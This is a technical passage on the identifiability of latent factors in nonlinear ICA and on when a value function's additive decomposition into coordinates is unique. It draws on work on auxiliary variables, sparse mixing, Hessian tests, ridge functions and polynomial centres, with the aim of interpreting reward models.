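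Two segments would not be enough. They provide only one difference, and we could slide points along the curves where that difference is constant without changing the distribution in either segment. Three segments also fail if the variances rise and fall in proportion. For example, with variances of (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), every rotation of a and b fits.

### Telling true pairs from shuffled pairs

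Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended this idea to factors that need not be Gaussian. They assume that the factors are independent once u is known:

log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + qₙ(zₙ, u).

The factors may still be dependent in the data as a whole. If one team of writers is both more accurate and briefer than another, accuracy and brevity are correlated overall, but they can be independent within each team.

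To learn the factors, Hyvärinen and his co-authors train a classifier. A true pair consists of an observation x and its own u, and a shuffled pair combines x with a u taken at random from the data. The network has to tell the two kinds apart, and its output, the log-odds that a pair is true, must have the form

r(x, u) = ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψₙ(hₙ(x), u).

There are as many learned coordinates h₁, …, hₙ as factors, and each learned function ψ takes only one coordinate as input. The proof that these coordinates recover the factors has four steps.

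1. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, r(x, u) equals log p(x | u) − log p(x). The stretching by f cancels, which leaves q₁(z₁, u) + … + qₙ(zₙ, u) − log p(z).
2. Write each factor as a function of the learned coordinates, zᵢ = vᵢ(h₁, …, hₙ), and differentiate both expressions for r with respect to two different coordinates, hⱼ and hₖ. The sum of ψ's gives zero, because no ψ contains both coordinates. The other expression must then also be zero:

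   Σᵢ [qᵢ″ (∂vᵢ/∂hⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂hₖ) + qᵢ′ ∂²vᵢ/∂hⱼ∂hₖ] − cⱼₖ = 0.

Here qᵢ′ and qᵢ″ are the first and second derivatives of qᵢ with respect to its factor. The term cⱼₖ comes from log p(z) and does not depend on u.
3. Evaluating this equation at 2n + 1 values of u and subtracting the one for u₀ from each of the others removes cⱼₖ. This leaves 2n linear equations in 2n unknowns, the n products of first derivatives and the n second derivatives of the vᵢ.
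4. If the equations are linearly independent, every unknown is zero. In particular, (∂vᵢ/∂hⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂hₖ) = 0 whenever j and k differ, so no factor varies with two learned coordinates.

The learned map is smooth and has an inverse, so each coordinate is paired with the same factor at every point. The method therefore recovers the factors up to reordering and an invertible change of each coordinate.

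The independence needed in step 4 is the assumption of variability. For a point z, let

w(z, u) = (q₁′(z₁, u), …, qₙ′(zₙ, u), q₁″(z₁, u), …, qₙ″(zₙ, u)).

The assumption is that for every z there are 2n + 1 values u₀, …, u₂ₙ for which the 2n vectors w(z, uⱼ) − w(z, u₀) are linearly independent. Two factors therefore need at least five values of u, and ten need at least 21. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard this as their only assumption that isn't weak or natural, since u has to affect the factors strongly and in diverse ways.

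The example with changing variances fails the condition no matter how many segments we add. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², q′ is −z/σ² and q″ is −1/σ², so q′ is always z times q″. With two factors, the vectors therefore span at most two of the four dimensions. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that the same happens whenever u controls a single parameter of each factor's distribution in this way. Their method then recovers a function of each factor, here the square, only up to a linear mixing. If the means also change, q′ and q″ can vary separately, and five suitable segments satisfy the condition.

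### Identifiable variational autoencoders

The argument about a′² needed only three segments because it assumed that the rival factors were Gaussian too. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) developed this approach into a general method. An ordinary VAE draws its latent coordinates from one fixed distribution. The paper's identifiable VAE (iVAE) draws them from a distribution p(z | u) whose parameters are learned functions of u. The observations are f(z) plus noise. There can be more measurements than factors, which the classifier's theorem does not allow.

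In exchange, the distribution of each factor given u must belong to an exponential family. Apart from a normalising constant, u then affects the log-density only through the weights in a sum of k fixed functions of the factor, called sufficient statistics. A Gaussian with a changing variance has one such statistic, z². If its mean changes as well, it has two, z and z². Hälvä and colleagues point out that the theory also requires knowing the exact noise distribution.

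The main theorem requires nk + 1 values of u at which the weights differ enough to form an invertible nk × nk matrix. The learned statistics then equal the true ones up to an invertible linear map and a constant. Two further theorems remove the mixing between factors. One applies when k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, and the other when k is 1 and the statistic is not monotonic. The statistic z² is not monotonic, because it falls and then rises, so the second of these covers two factors with changing variances. Here nk + 1 is 3, so three segments are needed, which agrees with the calculation above.

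If only the means of Gaussian factors change between segments, the statistic is z, which is monotonic. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the factors then remain mixed, because a rotated set of factors with adjusted means also fits every segment. So when we choose a label, it isn't enough to check that every factor's average differs between the label's values.

In a simulation with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, the iVAE's coordinates had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true factors after the best one-to-one matching. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE scored much lower. In another simulation, where the segment was easy to guess from one measurement, the iVAE separated the factors, while an earlier classifier-based method classified the segments accurately without separating the factors. The data were generated to satisfy the theorem's assumptions,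 so these simulations test whether training can find the solution, not whether real factors meet those assumptions. The published paper also claimed to cover discrete observations, such as written words, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

### Where the auxiliary variable can come from

Besides time, u could be a class label or a soundtrack that accompanies an image, but it can't simply be a function of x. If we used the measurement s = a + b as u, fixing u would make b equal to u − a, so the factors would not be independent given u. A network's own score of V = 3a + b fails for the same reason, since fixing V makes b equal to V − 3a. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that adding noise to u doesn't remove the problem, and they conclude that u must contribute information that x does not contain.

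A second view of the same situation can make the factors recoverable. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) describes a set-up in which the second view is produced by adding a random disturbance to each factor separately and then mixing the results with a different function. The factors remain independent given this second view because each disturbance affects only one of them. Without the disturbances, we could calculate the second view from the first, so it would add no information.

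An experimenter can produce variation deliberately by intervening on one factor at a time to change its distribution, which creates segments like 1 and 2 in the table. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) list several recovery results from 2022 and 2023 for such data and note that at least one allows general mixing functions. The proof of that result first recovers the factors up to a linear map, then removes the mixing.

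With time series, we may not need to observe u at all. Hälvä and colleagues assume that the factors are independent processes and that each factor's values at different times depend on one another. This dependence must exist almost everywhere, and at most one factor may have dependence of a simple form typical of Gaussian processes. They then recover the factors up to reordering and one-coordinate changes, even if the measurements contain noise of an unknown distribution. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) achieves the same kind of recovery by using each signal's values before and after a given moment as that signal's auxiliary variable. The signals must depend on their own contexts in sufficiently different ways. If two Gaussian signals have the same dependence after rescaling, any rotation of them fits equally well.

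### Sparse mixing

All these methods need data that vary in a useful way. When we have only independent draws of x, we have to restrict the mixing function instead. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) does this by limiting which factors affect which measurements. Its structural sparsity condition requires that, for every factor, some set of measurements has only that factor in common.

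Suppose there are three factors, accuracy a, brevity b and politeness c. One measurement depends on a and b, another on b and c, and a third on a and c. The two measurements that involve a have only a in common, and the same holds for b and c. These measurements satisfy the condition even though each one mixes two factors, possibly nonlinearly.

Zheng and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent, that the mixing function and its inverse are smooth, and that the strength of the dependences varies enough from point to point. The learner must choose a mixing function with no more dependences than the true one. Under these assumptions, the learner recovers the factors up to reordering and a separate transformation of each factor, because wrongly mixed coordinates would need more dependences to explain the same measurements. This works even for Gaussian factors under linear mixing,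 provided an extra technical condition holds, because rotating the factors fills in zeros of the mixing matrix.

With two factors and two measurements, the condition holds only if each measurement depends on a single factor, in which case there is no mixing to undo. In the earlier example with measurements s = a + b and b, the true factors a and b give three dependences: s on a, s on b, and b on itself. The rival pair, s and brevity's share r, also gives three, because s depends only on itself while b depends on both s and r. We therefore can't identify the correct pair by counting dependences.

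The condition is plausible for instruments that each respond to a few causes, but less so for the pixels of a photograph, since a change in lighting can affect all of them at once. Zheng and colleagues report results on images that suggest the conditions may hold in some practical cases. The theorem also requires as many measurements as factors. Their result for nonlinear mixing with more measurements than factors rules out only rotations.

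### Geometric restrictions

Independent mechanism analysis, the proposal by Gresele and colleagues that factors should have perpendicular effects, restricts the geometry of the mixing and not the number of dependences. The effect of factor zᵢ at a point is the vector ∂f/∂zᵢ, which gives the direction and rate at which the data move when zᵢ changes. Gresele and colleagues measure departures from the assumption by

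Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂zᵢ‖ − log |det J|,

where J is the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The measure compares the volume of a rectangular box, with sides as long as the effects, to the volume of the slanted box that the effects actually span. It is zero when the effects are perpendicular and positive otherwise.

Darmois's construction fails this test. Gresele and colleagues prove that if any two measurements are dependent, the measure has a positive average for the coordinates the construction produces. It is zero for true factors with perpendicular effects, so the test can distinguish those factors from Darmois's coordinates. In simulations with 1,000 random mixing functions of two factors, all the Darmois solutions scored significantly above zero. Penalising the measure during training then improved recovery of the true factors in experiments with five and seven factors.

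The criterion can mislead when the true factors' effects are not perpendicular. For measurements s and b, the effects of accuracy and brevity are 45 degrees apart, and the measure is log √2, or about 0.35. For the rival pair, s and r, it averages about 0.13, so a learning method that selects for perpendicular effects would choose the wrong pair.

Even when the assumption holds, more than one set of coordinates can fit. For example, if a point's horizontal and vertical positions in the plane are independent standard Gaussians, then its angle θ is uniformly random and independent of its distance ρ from the origin. The coordinates in each pair are independent and have perpendicular effects, so the criterion can't distinguish the two pairs. Buchholz and colleagues studied how much each geometric restriction helps to recover the factors. The table combines their findings with a 2021 result on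 distance-preserving functions, as Buchholz and Schölkopf state it.

| Permitted mixing functions | Other assumptions | What independent draws of x determine |
|---|---|---|
| Locally distance-preserving | Non-Gaussian factors | The factors, up to order and sign |
| Angle-preserving, three or more factors | At most one Gaussian factor, densities smooth on some interval | The factors, up to order, sign, shifts and one common scale |
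| Perpendicular effects | Technical conditions on the factors | A weaker, local form of identifiability; the full question was open in 2022 |
| Volume-preserving | None that helps | Not the factors, even locally |

Local identifiability means, roughly, that the true solution is not part of a continuous family of alternative solutions, although a separate alternative may exist elsewhere. Requiring a function to preserve volume is a severe restriction, but it does not make the factors recoverable. Such a function can still mix the factors, just as stirring a liquid mixes it without compressing it.

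Real data usually have many more measurements than factors. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extended the assumption that factors have perpendicular effects on the measurements to this case, and found that it still avoids several forms of non-identifiability. The assumption may also be easier to satisfy with many measurements, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular.

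### Limited data and approximate assumptions

The theorems so far assume unlimited data and exact assumptions. Lyu and Fu proved the first bound for the classifier method with a limited sample. They measure failure by the second derivatives ∂²vᵢ/∂hⱼ∂hₖ, which are all zero when the method has separated the factors. The bound has three main parts:

- The sampling part of the bound on the average squared size of these derivatives falls as N^(−1/4), where N is the sample size. Halving it takes sixteen times as much data.
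- A larger network can fit the ideal classifier more closely, but it also needs more data.
- The bound grows as the vectors in the assumption of variability come closer to being linearly dependent. A label that barely satisfies the condition may be useless in practice.

Lyu and Fu ran simulations with two factors and five time segments, the minimum that the theorem allows. Recovery improved as they widened the layers from 4 to 64 units, then declined as the width approached 512.

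Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a faster rate for an ideal learner that finds the best fit to its sample. The number of observations needed is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

Here d is the number of factors, ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and Δ measures how diversely u affects the factors. Jiang's simulations closely matched the predicted effects of d and Δ, but not the effect of sample size. The theory predicts that a hundred times as much data should reduce the error tenfold. In the first configuration where the error fell at all, the scaling exponent was −0.0014, so the same increase in data would reduce the error by less than 1%. Jiang attributes this to training that stops short of the ideal fit. So a developer can't use the formula to promise that more data will make a trained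 network's coordinates accurate.

Small violations of the assumptions can matter more than the sample size. Buchholz and Schölkopf examine recovery results for piecewise-linear mixing functions, which are identifiable up to a linear map when the factors are Gaussian. But piecewise-linear functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre. This rotation leaves a round Gaussian distribution unchanged. By the theorem, its piecewise-linear approximation can be distinguished from no mixing at all, even though the two produce almost identical data.

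In one test, a VAE started from the true piecewise-linear mixing and its inverse, but training moved it to a simple orthogonal transformation. The evidence in the data was too weak to overcome the VAE's bias, even though the theorem applied.

Distance-preserving functions are more robust. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that if the mixing function is close to distance-preserving, a learner can recover the factors up to a linear map and a small error. They also prove that linear ICA still works approximately under a small nonlinear disturbance. Together, the two results show that a learner can approximately recover the separate factors. Their analysis requires exactly independent factors and perfect knowledge of the data distribution.

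Liu tested two signals that were not independent because they depended on a shared variable, and that were then mixed linearly. The true signals formed a heart when plotted against each other. Linear ICA returned a tilted heart, and the iVAE lost the shape. One version of Liu's method recovered the heart, and another recovered it with some distortion.

### The consequence for a value function

Under most of these theorems, each recovered coordinate can be any invertible function of its factor. Transforming each factor separately in this way keeps V additive, as in the earlier example of cubing accuracy. The inverse also transforms each coordinate separately, so V is additive in the recovered coordinates exactly when it is additive in the factors.

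Each part's contribution to the difference between two scores also stays the same, whatever scales the learner uses for the two coordinates. With V = 3a + b, where a is accuracy and b is brevity, the answer with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 7, and the answer with a = 1 and b = 3 scores 6. Accuracy contributes +3 to this difference and brevity contributes −2.

The weights and the shapes of the curves aren't preserved, because they depend on the scale of each coordinate. Recovering the shapes takes stronger assumptions. Zheng and colleagues show that if the factors are Gaussian and the mixing also preserves volume, a learner that has already separated the factors recovers each one up to a linear change. Straight lines then stay straight, but their slopes still depend on the units. When a theorem recovers the factors only up to a linear mixing, as it does for Gaussian factors with changing means,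 3a + b and 2s + d both remain possible readings.

Even perfectly recovered factors describe the data, not the network that scores them. The procedure never uses V, so with the same reward model it would have returned s and d if their variances had changed between the segments instead of those of a and b. A network can also score a combination of factors that no single recovered coordinate represents. For example, it might respond to the contrast between the lamp and the wall in a photograph of a room. If its score were ab, correctly recovering a and b would show that it does not add a separate value for each.

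## When does a value function single out the coordinates in which it is additive?

Although a score of ab has no separate parts for accuracy and brevity, it does split into a sum in the coordinates s = a + b and d = a − b, because

ab = (s² − d²)/4.

We can also take V as given and look for coordinates in which it is additive, rather than first recovering factors from the data and then checking whether V is additive in them. If there were only one such set of coordinates, apart from order and scale, there would be only one way to divide the score. Whether there is only one depends on how V curves and on which changes of coordinates we allow.

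### Two tests for additivity

Suppose V = v₁(a) + v₂(b). The slope of V with respect to a is v₁′(a), which doesn't depend on b, so the mixed second derivative ∂²V/∂a∂b is zero. Conversely, if the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the slope with respect to a doesn't depend on b. Integrating that slope over a then gives V as a function of a plus a function of b.

With more coordinates, the same holds for every pair, so V is additive exactly when its Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, is diagonal at every point. *Factorizing Multivariate Function Classes* (Lin, 1997) proves this for groups of coordinates as well as single ones. The argument relies on moves parallel to the axes, so it works inside a box but can fail in a region with separate arms, such as a U. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* (Theis, 2004) applies the test to the logarithm of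 a probability density, as in the earlier proof for linear ICA. Here we apply it to a score.

Many networks are piecewise linear, because their units set negative numbers to zero and otherwise do only linear arithmetic. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the Hessian tells us nothing. We can compare the scores at the four corners of a rectangle instead:

V(a′, b′) − V(a′, b) − V(a, b′) + V(a, b).

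If V is additive, every part appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero. If the result is zero for every rectangle, we can fix one corner (a₀, b₀) and rearrange to get

V(a, b) = V(a, b₀) + V(a₀, b) − V(a₀, b₀),

which is a sum of a function of a and a function of b. With more coordinates, we test each pair while holding the others fixed.

For example, take the rectangle with corners (a, b) = (±1, ±1). For V = max(0, a) + max(0, b), the mixed difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For V = max(0, a + b), it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so this function is not additive in a and b, even though its Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line a + b = 0.

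### From accuracy and brevity to sum and difference

If the old coordinates are z = By for some invertible matrix B, the Hessian H becomes BᵀHB in the new coordinates y, as Lin shows. For s and d, this makes the mixed entry

∂²V/∂s∂d = ¼(∂²V/∂a² − ∂²V/∂b²).

V is therefore additive in s and d exactly when its curvature along a equals its curvature along b at every point. The table shows the results of this test for five functions.

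| V | Curvature along a | Curvature along b | V in terms of s and d | Additive in a and b? | Additive in s and d? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + b | 0 | 0 | 2s + d | Yes | Yes |
| a² + b² | 2 | 2 | (s² + d²)/2 | Yes | Yes |
| ab | 0 | 0 | (s² − d²)/4 | No | Yes |
| 2a² + b² | 4 | 2 | (3s² + 2sd + 3d²)/4 | Yes | No |
| a³ + b³ | 6a | 6b | s³/4 + 3sd²/4 | Yes | No |

The second row shows that a curved V can be as ambiguous as a linear one. Someone who used a and b would say that the network values accuracy and brevity, each with increasing returns. Someone who used s and d would say that it values overall quality and also rewards answers that are lopsided in either direction.

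The product ab has a second additive form. If a and b are positive, log V = log a + log b, so the score is additive in accuracy and brevity on a logarithmic scale. Additivity therefore depends on the scale we choose for the total as well as on the coordinates. This matters for networks that squash their final score into a fixed range, such as from a loss to a win, because squashing a sum usually makes it non-additive. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, point out that we can undo such a step if we know the function and it is one-to-one.

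### Quadratic scores

In the table, 2a² + b² was additive in a and b but not in s and d. Other rotations also break additivity. If we rotate the axes by an angle θ, the mixed entry of the Hessian becomes, up to sign, the difference between the curvatures times sin θ cos θ. This is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the axes are again a and b.

But rotations are only some of the possible linear changes. Let p = √2a + b and q = √2a − b. Then

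2a² + b² = (p² + q²)/2,

so V is also additive in p and q, each of which mixes accuracy with brevity. The unequal curvatures seemed to fix the axes only because we had fixed the units. If we multiply a by √2, the two curvatures become equal, and every rotation of the rescaled coordinates works.

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, avoid this problem by building the restriction into the network. Their network is a sum of functions, each applied to one weighted sum of the inputs, and training keeps the weight vectors perpendicular. They prove that the parts are unique if at most one of them is linear and no two quadratic parts have the same coefficient. The result suits inputs with agreed units, because rescaling one coordinate changes which directions are perpendicular. For a learned representation, the units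 would need to be justified first.

Lin explains the difference by counting. A Hessian has n(n − 1)/2 distinct mixed entries, and a rotation in n dimensions has the same number of free angles, so the Hessian at one point can be enough to determine the rotation. A general linear change has n(n − 1) free parameters once we ignore the scale of each coordinate, so we need the Hessians at two points. A second point doesn't help if V is quadratic, because the Hessian is then the same everywhere.

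Lin tried the two-point method on a mixture of two audio recordings, with the log-density of the data in place of V. He estimated the Hessian in 394 cells of a histogram of 32,000 samples and solved the equations for every pair of cells. The solutions clustered around two directions, both within a degree of the true ones.

### Why varying curvature fixes a coordinate

The Hessian of a³ + b³ does change from point to point, and this is enough to fix both coordinates under linear changes. A general result follows from the rule for transforming the Hessian. Suppose V = v₁(z₁) + … + vₙ(zₙ), and the second derivative of v₁ is not constant. Then every linear basis in which V is additive must contain z₁, up to scale.

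1. Let y = Az be any rival coordinates in which V is also additive. Write D for the Hessian in the coordinates z and E for the Hessian in the coordinates y. Both are diagonal everywhere, and D = AᵀEA.
2. Move z₁ between two values where v₁″ differs, and keep the other coordinates of z fixed. Only the first diagonal entry of D changes, by some nonzero amount c. The change in D is therefore a matrix of rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.
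3. The change in E must also have rank one, because multiplying by invertible matrices doesn't alter the rank. It is also diagonal, so exactly one of its entries, say the j-th, is nonzero.
4. The change in D is then a multiple of αᵀα, where α is the j-th row of A. For this matrix to have only its first diagonal entry nonzero, α must be zero everywhere except in its first place. So yⱼ is a multiple of z₁.

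In the example, raising a by 1 increases the second derivative of a³ + b³ in a by 6 and leaves the rest of the Hessian unchanged. In the coordinates s and d, the same change adds 1.5 to all four entries, including the off-diagonal ones, so the Hessian in those coordinates can't be diagonal both before and after.

If the curvature of every part varies, the whole basis is fixed up to order and scale. If some part is linear, its coordinate is not fixed. For example, let V = a³ + b and define b′ = b + 3a. Then

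V = (a³ − 3a) + b′.

The new coordinates keep a, as they must, but replace brevity with a mixture, b′, which changes the accuracy term to a³ − 3a. This term falls as a rises from −1 to 1, so a reader who used a and b′ would conclude that the network penalizes improvements in accuracy over that range. Yet raising a with b held fixed always raises the score, although the rate of increase is zero at a = 0.

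Piecewise-linear functions have bends instead of varying curvature. An additive one bends only where a single coordinate crosses a fixed value. So if V bends along the line a = 0, any other basis in which V is additive must have a coordinate that is constant along this line, and that coordinate must be a multiple of a. One bend in each additive term is enough to determine the basis. But deep networks usually bend along surfaces that themselves have corners, and no linear basis makes such a V exactly additive.

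The result also assumes that we can measure the change in curvature. Let V = a² + b² + 0.01(a³ + b³), with a and b between −1 and 1. In principle, the cubic terms rule out s and d as additive coordinates. But the only term that mixes s and d is 0.0075sd², which never exceeds 0.009 in size, while V reaches 2.02. Dropping that term leaves a function that is additive in s and d and closely approximates V.

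### Uniqueness theorems for ridge functions

Statisticians and approximation theorists study the same problem using ridge functions. A ridge function depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs, g(w·z), and is constant along every plane perpendicular to w. Ismailov (2020), in *Notes on Ridge Functions and Neural Networks*, traces the term to work on computerised tomography, which reconstructs an image from its totals along straight lines. If V is additive in some linear basis, each of its parts is a ridge function of the original coordinates. The question of whether a rival basis exists is therefore whether V can be a sum of ridge functions in more than one way.

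Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, proved that the directions are unique, up to scale, if they are linearly independent and at most one ridge function is quadratic. If several are quadratic, the non-quadratic ridge functions and their directions are still identifiable, but the quadratic ones are not. Yang and colleagues state the theorem with the extra condition that at most one ridge function is linear and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. This condition rules out replacing b with b + 3a in the example above, but again only once the units are fixed.

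The four-step derivation used second derivatives of the parts, but at first we know only that V is smooth. This does no harm, because the parts are as smooth as V whenever the directions are linearly independent, as Aliev and Ismailov (2020) explain in *A Representation Problem for Smooth Sums of Ridge Functions*.

Independence fails when a list of parts has more entries than the representation has dimensions. In that case the parts can be ambiguous even if everyone agrees on the directions. According to Ismailov's notes, the ridge functions for k fixed directions, no two of them parallel, are then unique only up to polynomials of degree k − 2. With the four directions a, b, s and d, for instance,

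a² + b² − s²/2 − d²/2 = 0,

so we can add any multiple of the left-hand side to a list of parts without changing a single score. A reader could in this way move as much quadratic value as they liked from accuracy and brevity to the sum and the difference.

### Finding the basis from the score

So far we have started from a basis in which V is additive and looked for others. An analyst with a trained network would usually not have such a basis. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies, 2018) gives a method for finding one. If V is a sum of n ridge functions, its Hessian at every point is a weighted sum of the same n rank-one matrices, one for each ridge direction. The method estimates the Hessian at many random points, finds the space these Hessians span, and searches it for rank-one matrices.

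Fornasier and colleagues prove that the search recovers the directions, with some tolerance for error, when there are no more parts than dimensions and the Hessians vary enough to span all n rank-one matrices. The function a² + b² fails the second condition because its Hessian is the same everywhere. The method needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 evaluations of V for each Hessian, which is 6 for two coordinates but about 2.1 million for 2,048.

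For a polynomial V, an algebraic test decides whether a suitable basis exists. It uses the centre of V, the set of constant matrices X for which HX is symmetric at every point. If V is additive in some linear basis, the centre contains, for each new coordinate, the matrix that keeps that coordinate and sets the others to zero. Each of these matrices equals its own square, and the product of any two different ones is zero. *Deriving Newton's Canonical Forms of Cubic Curves via the Center of Polynomials* (2026) also states the converse. If the centre contains n nonzero matrices with these properties that add up to the identity, some linear change of coordinates, possibly with a shift, turns V into a sum of one-variable polynomials.

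Suppose an analyst has only the formula V = s³/4 + 3sd²/4 and has never heard of a and b. The Hessian is

H = (3/2) × [s, d; d, s],

where the semicolon separates the rows. We can work out that HX is symmetric for all s and d exactly when X has the form [x, y; y, x]. Apart from zero and the identity, only two matrices of this form are unchanged by squaring:

½[1, 1; 1, 1] and ½[1, −1; −1, 1].

Their sum is the identity, and their product is zero. The first keeps only s + d, which is 2a, and the second keeps only s − d, which is 2b. The analyst would therefore recover accuracy and brevity, up to scale, from the score alone.

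For a² + b², the same calculation gives a centre that contains every symmetric matrix, so there are infinitely many suitable pairs, one for each choice of perpendicular axes. For a²b, the only matrices in the centre that are unchanged by squaring are zero and the identity, so no linear change of coordinates makes the function additive.

Like a²b, most complicated functions are not additive in any linear basis. For example, a polynomial in ten coordinates whose terms all have degree 3 has 220 coefficients, while a sum of ten cubes of weighted sums has only 100 adjustable numbers. A network's score would need a special structure to be additive in some linear basis. When an additive split exists, it is usually unique. *On Centers and Direct Sum Decompositions of Higher Degree Forms* (2020) proves that if all of a polynomial's terms have the same degree, greater than 2, and no change of basis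 can remove a variable, then its finest possible split is unique up to the order of the parts and changes of basis within each part. *Direct Sum and Direct Product Decompositions of Multivariate Functions* (2026) extends the use of the centre from polynomials to more general functions.

### Data have to fill the space

All of these arguments rely on changing one coordinate while holding the others fixed, so they apply only when the resulting combinations have scores. If those combinations never occur, a function that isn't additive can look additive. Suppose b = a² in every available answer. Then ab equals a³ on those answers, which depends on accuracy alone, so no test on them could distinguish the product from an additive function.

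Ismailov (2015), in *On the Representation by Linear Superpositions*, gives a criterion for additivity in terms of closed paths. A closed path is a finite set of points with nonzero weights such that, for each coordinate, the weights of the points with the same value of that coordinate add up to zero. In two dimensions, the corners of a rectangle form a closed path when weighted alternately +1 and −1. In three dimensions, the points (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) form one with weights −2, 1, 1, 1 and −1. A function is additive on a set of points exactly when its weighted sum of scores is zero on every closed path in the set. If the set contains no closed path, every function on it is additive.

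In a sample of real representations, two inputs rarely share the exact value of any component of h, because the components are usually decimals with many digits. The sample may then contain no closed path, in which case some additive function will fit all its scores perfectly, even if the network's score depends strongly on combinations of components. We could require the parts of the additive function to be smooth, so that nearby values count as shared, but a sample in 2,048 dimensions would still not include most combinations of values.

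An analyst who has the network can avoid the shortage by making up vectors h and running the rest of the network on them, so the four corners of a rectangle are always available. However, the network might never produce some of these vectors from a real input. Additivity at those vectors would be a property of the formula for V and wouldn't show how the network scores actual answers or positions.

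### Nonlinear changes of coordinates

Recovery theorems for nonlinear mixing have to rule out nonlinear changes of coordinates, and the additivity of a single score does not help with this. Wherever V has a nonzero slope with respect to a, we can replace the coordinate a with V itself, just as we used c = 3a + b earlier, and V is then trivially additive.

We can also make a list of two values instead of one by taking almost any function g as the first coordinate and V − g as the second, since the two always add up to V. These are valid coordinates near any point where the gradients of g and V are not parallel. For example, if V = 3a + b with a and b positive, we can let g = a/b, the ratio of accuracy to brevity. We can then recover a and b from g and V − g.

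| a | b | First part: a/b | Second part: 3a + b − a/b | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 5.67 | 6 |

With n coordinates, we can choose n − 1 of the parts in this way and set the last equal to V minus their sum. A peak or trough of V needs separate treatment, because all the slopes are zero there. If the Hessian at that point is invertible, the Morse lemma from differential topology provides coordinates near it in which V is a constant plus or minus a sum of squares, which is also additive.

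Also requiring the coordinates to be independent eliminates some rivals, but not all of them. For example, suppose a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Then s and the percentile of b among cases with the same s are independent, but 3a + b is not additive in them. However, Darmois's construction can start from any suitable first coordinate, including V, which we can pair with the percentile of b among cases with the same V. These two coordinates are independent, and V is additive in them because it is one of them.

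### Pictures have many outputs

Additivity is much more informative about the coordinates when a function has many outputs. Lachapelle and colleagues study decoders, which turn latent factors into images. A decoder is additive if the image is a sum of simpler images, each depending on one factor or block of factors. A scene with several separate objects is a natural example.

Suppose that two true factors a and b determine each output as xₖ = uₖ(a) + wₖ(b), and that every output is also additive in the learned coordinates p and q. The mixed derivative of xₖ with respect to p and q must then be zero:

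uₖ′ ∂²a/∂p∂q + uₖ″ (∂a/∂p)(∂a/∂q) + wₖ′ ∂²b/∂p∂q + wₖ″ (∂b/∂p)(∂b/∂q) = 0.

The four unknown expressions in a and b are the same for every output. Each output gives one equation, so four outputs with linearly independent coefficients force all four unknowns to be zero. In particular, neither a nor b can vary with both p and q. The proof for the classifier with an auxiliary variable uses the same algebra, with values of u in place of outputs.

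With n single factors there are 2n unknowns, so the theorem needs at least 2n outputs. A single value function gives only one equation, which is why the previous constructions had so much freedom. The condition also requires enough curvature. If every output is linear, all the second derivatives are zero, and the factors can remain mixed no matter how many outputs there are.

Lachapelle and colleagues also assume that the decoder is smooth and one-to-one, that the learner uses the right number of coordinates, and that it reconstructs the images perfectly. To pair each learned coordinate with the same factor across all the images, they further need the factors to cover a connected region and each part of the decoder to be one-to-one. They do not need the factors to be independent.

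They tested the theorem on images of two coloured balls that moved up and down, with the height of each ball as a factor. Each image had 64 × 64 pixels and three colour channels, so the decoder had 12,288 outputs. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half, so the heights were dependent. They trained an additive and a non-additive decoder, each from 10 random starts, and used rank correlation to score how well the learned coordinates matched the true heights, where 100 is perfect. In a second test the balls also moved sideways, and the score measured how well each learned block of two coordinates predicted the position of one ball.

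| Images | Additive decoder | Non-additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement, both balls never high | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Movement in two directions, independent positions | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Movement in two directions, dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders reconstructed the images with very small errors, so accurate reconstruction was not enough to separate the balls. Only the additive decoder could also draw both balls in the upper half, a combination absent from its training images. The experiment left out images in which one ball hides part of the other, because an additive decoder can't represent them. It therefore supports the theorem for scenes that are sums, which excludes most photographs.

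### What several value heads could do

A network can have several value heads, which are separate outputs that each score the same representation. Under linear changes of coordinates, two heads can together fix a basis that neither could fix alone. For example, V₁ = a² + b² is additive exactly when the coordinate axes are perpendicular, and the only perpendicular axes in which V₂ = 2a² + b² is also additive are those of a and b. The two heads together therefore determine the coordinates up to order and scale.

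*Simultaneous direct sum decompositions of several multivariate polynomials* (2025) develops the general theory for polynomials. A change of basis splits all the polynomials at once only if the matrices that pick out the new coordinates belong to the polynomials' common centre. As heads are added, the set of bases that split all of them can therefore only shrink or stay the same.

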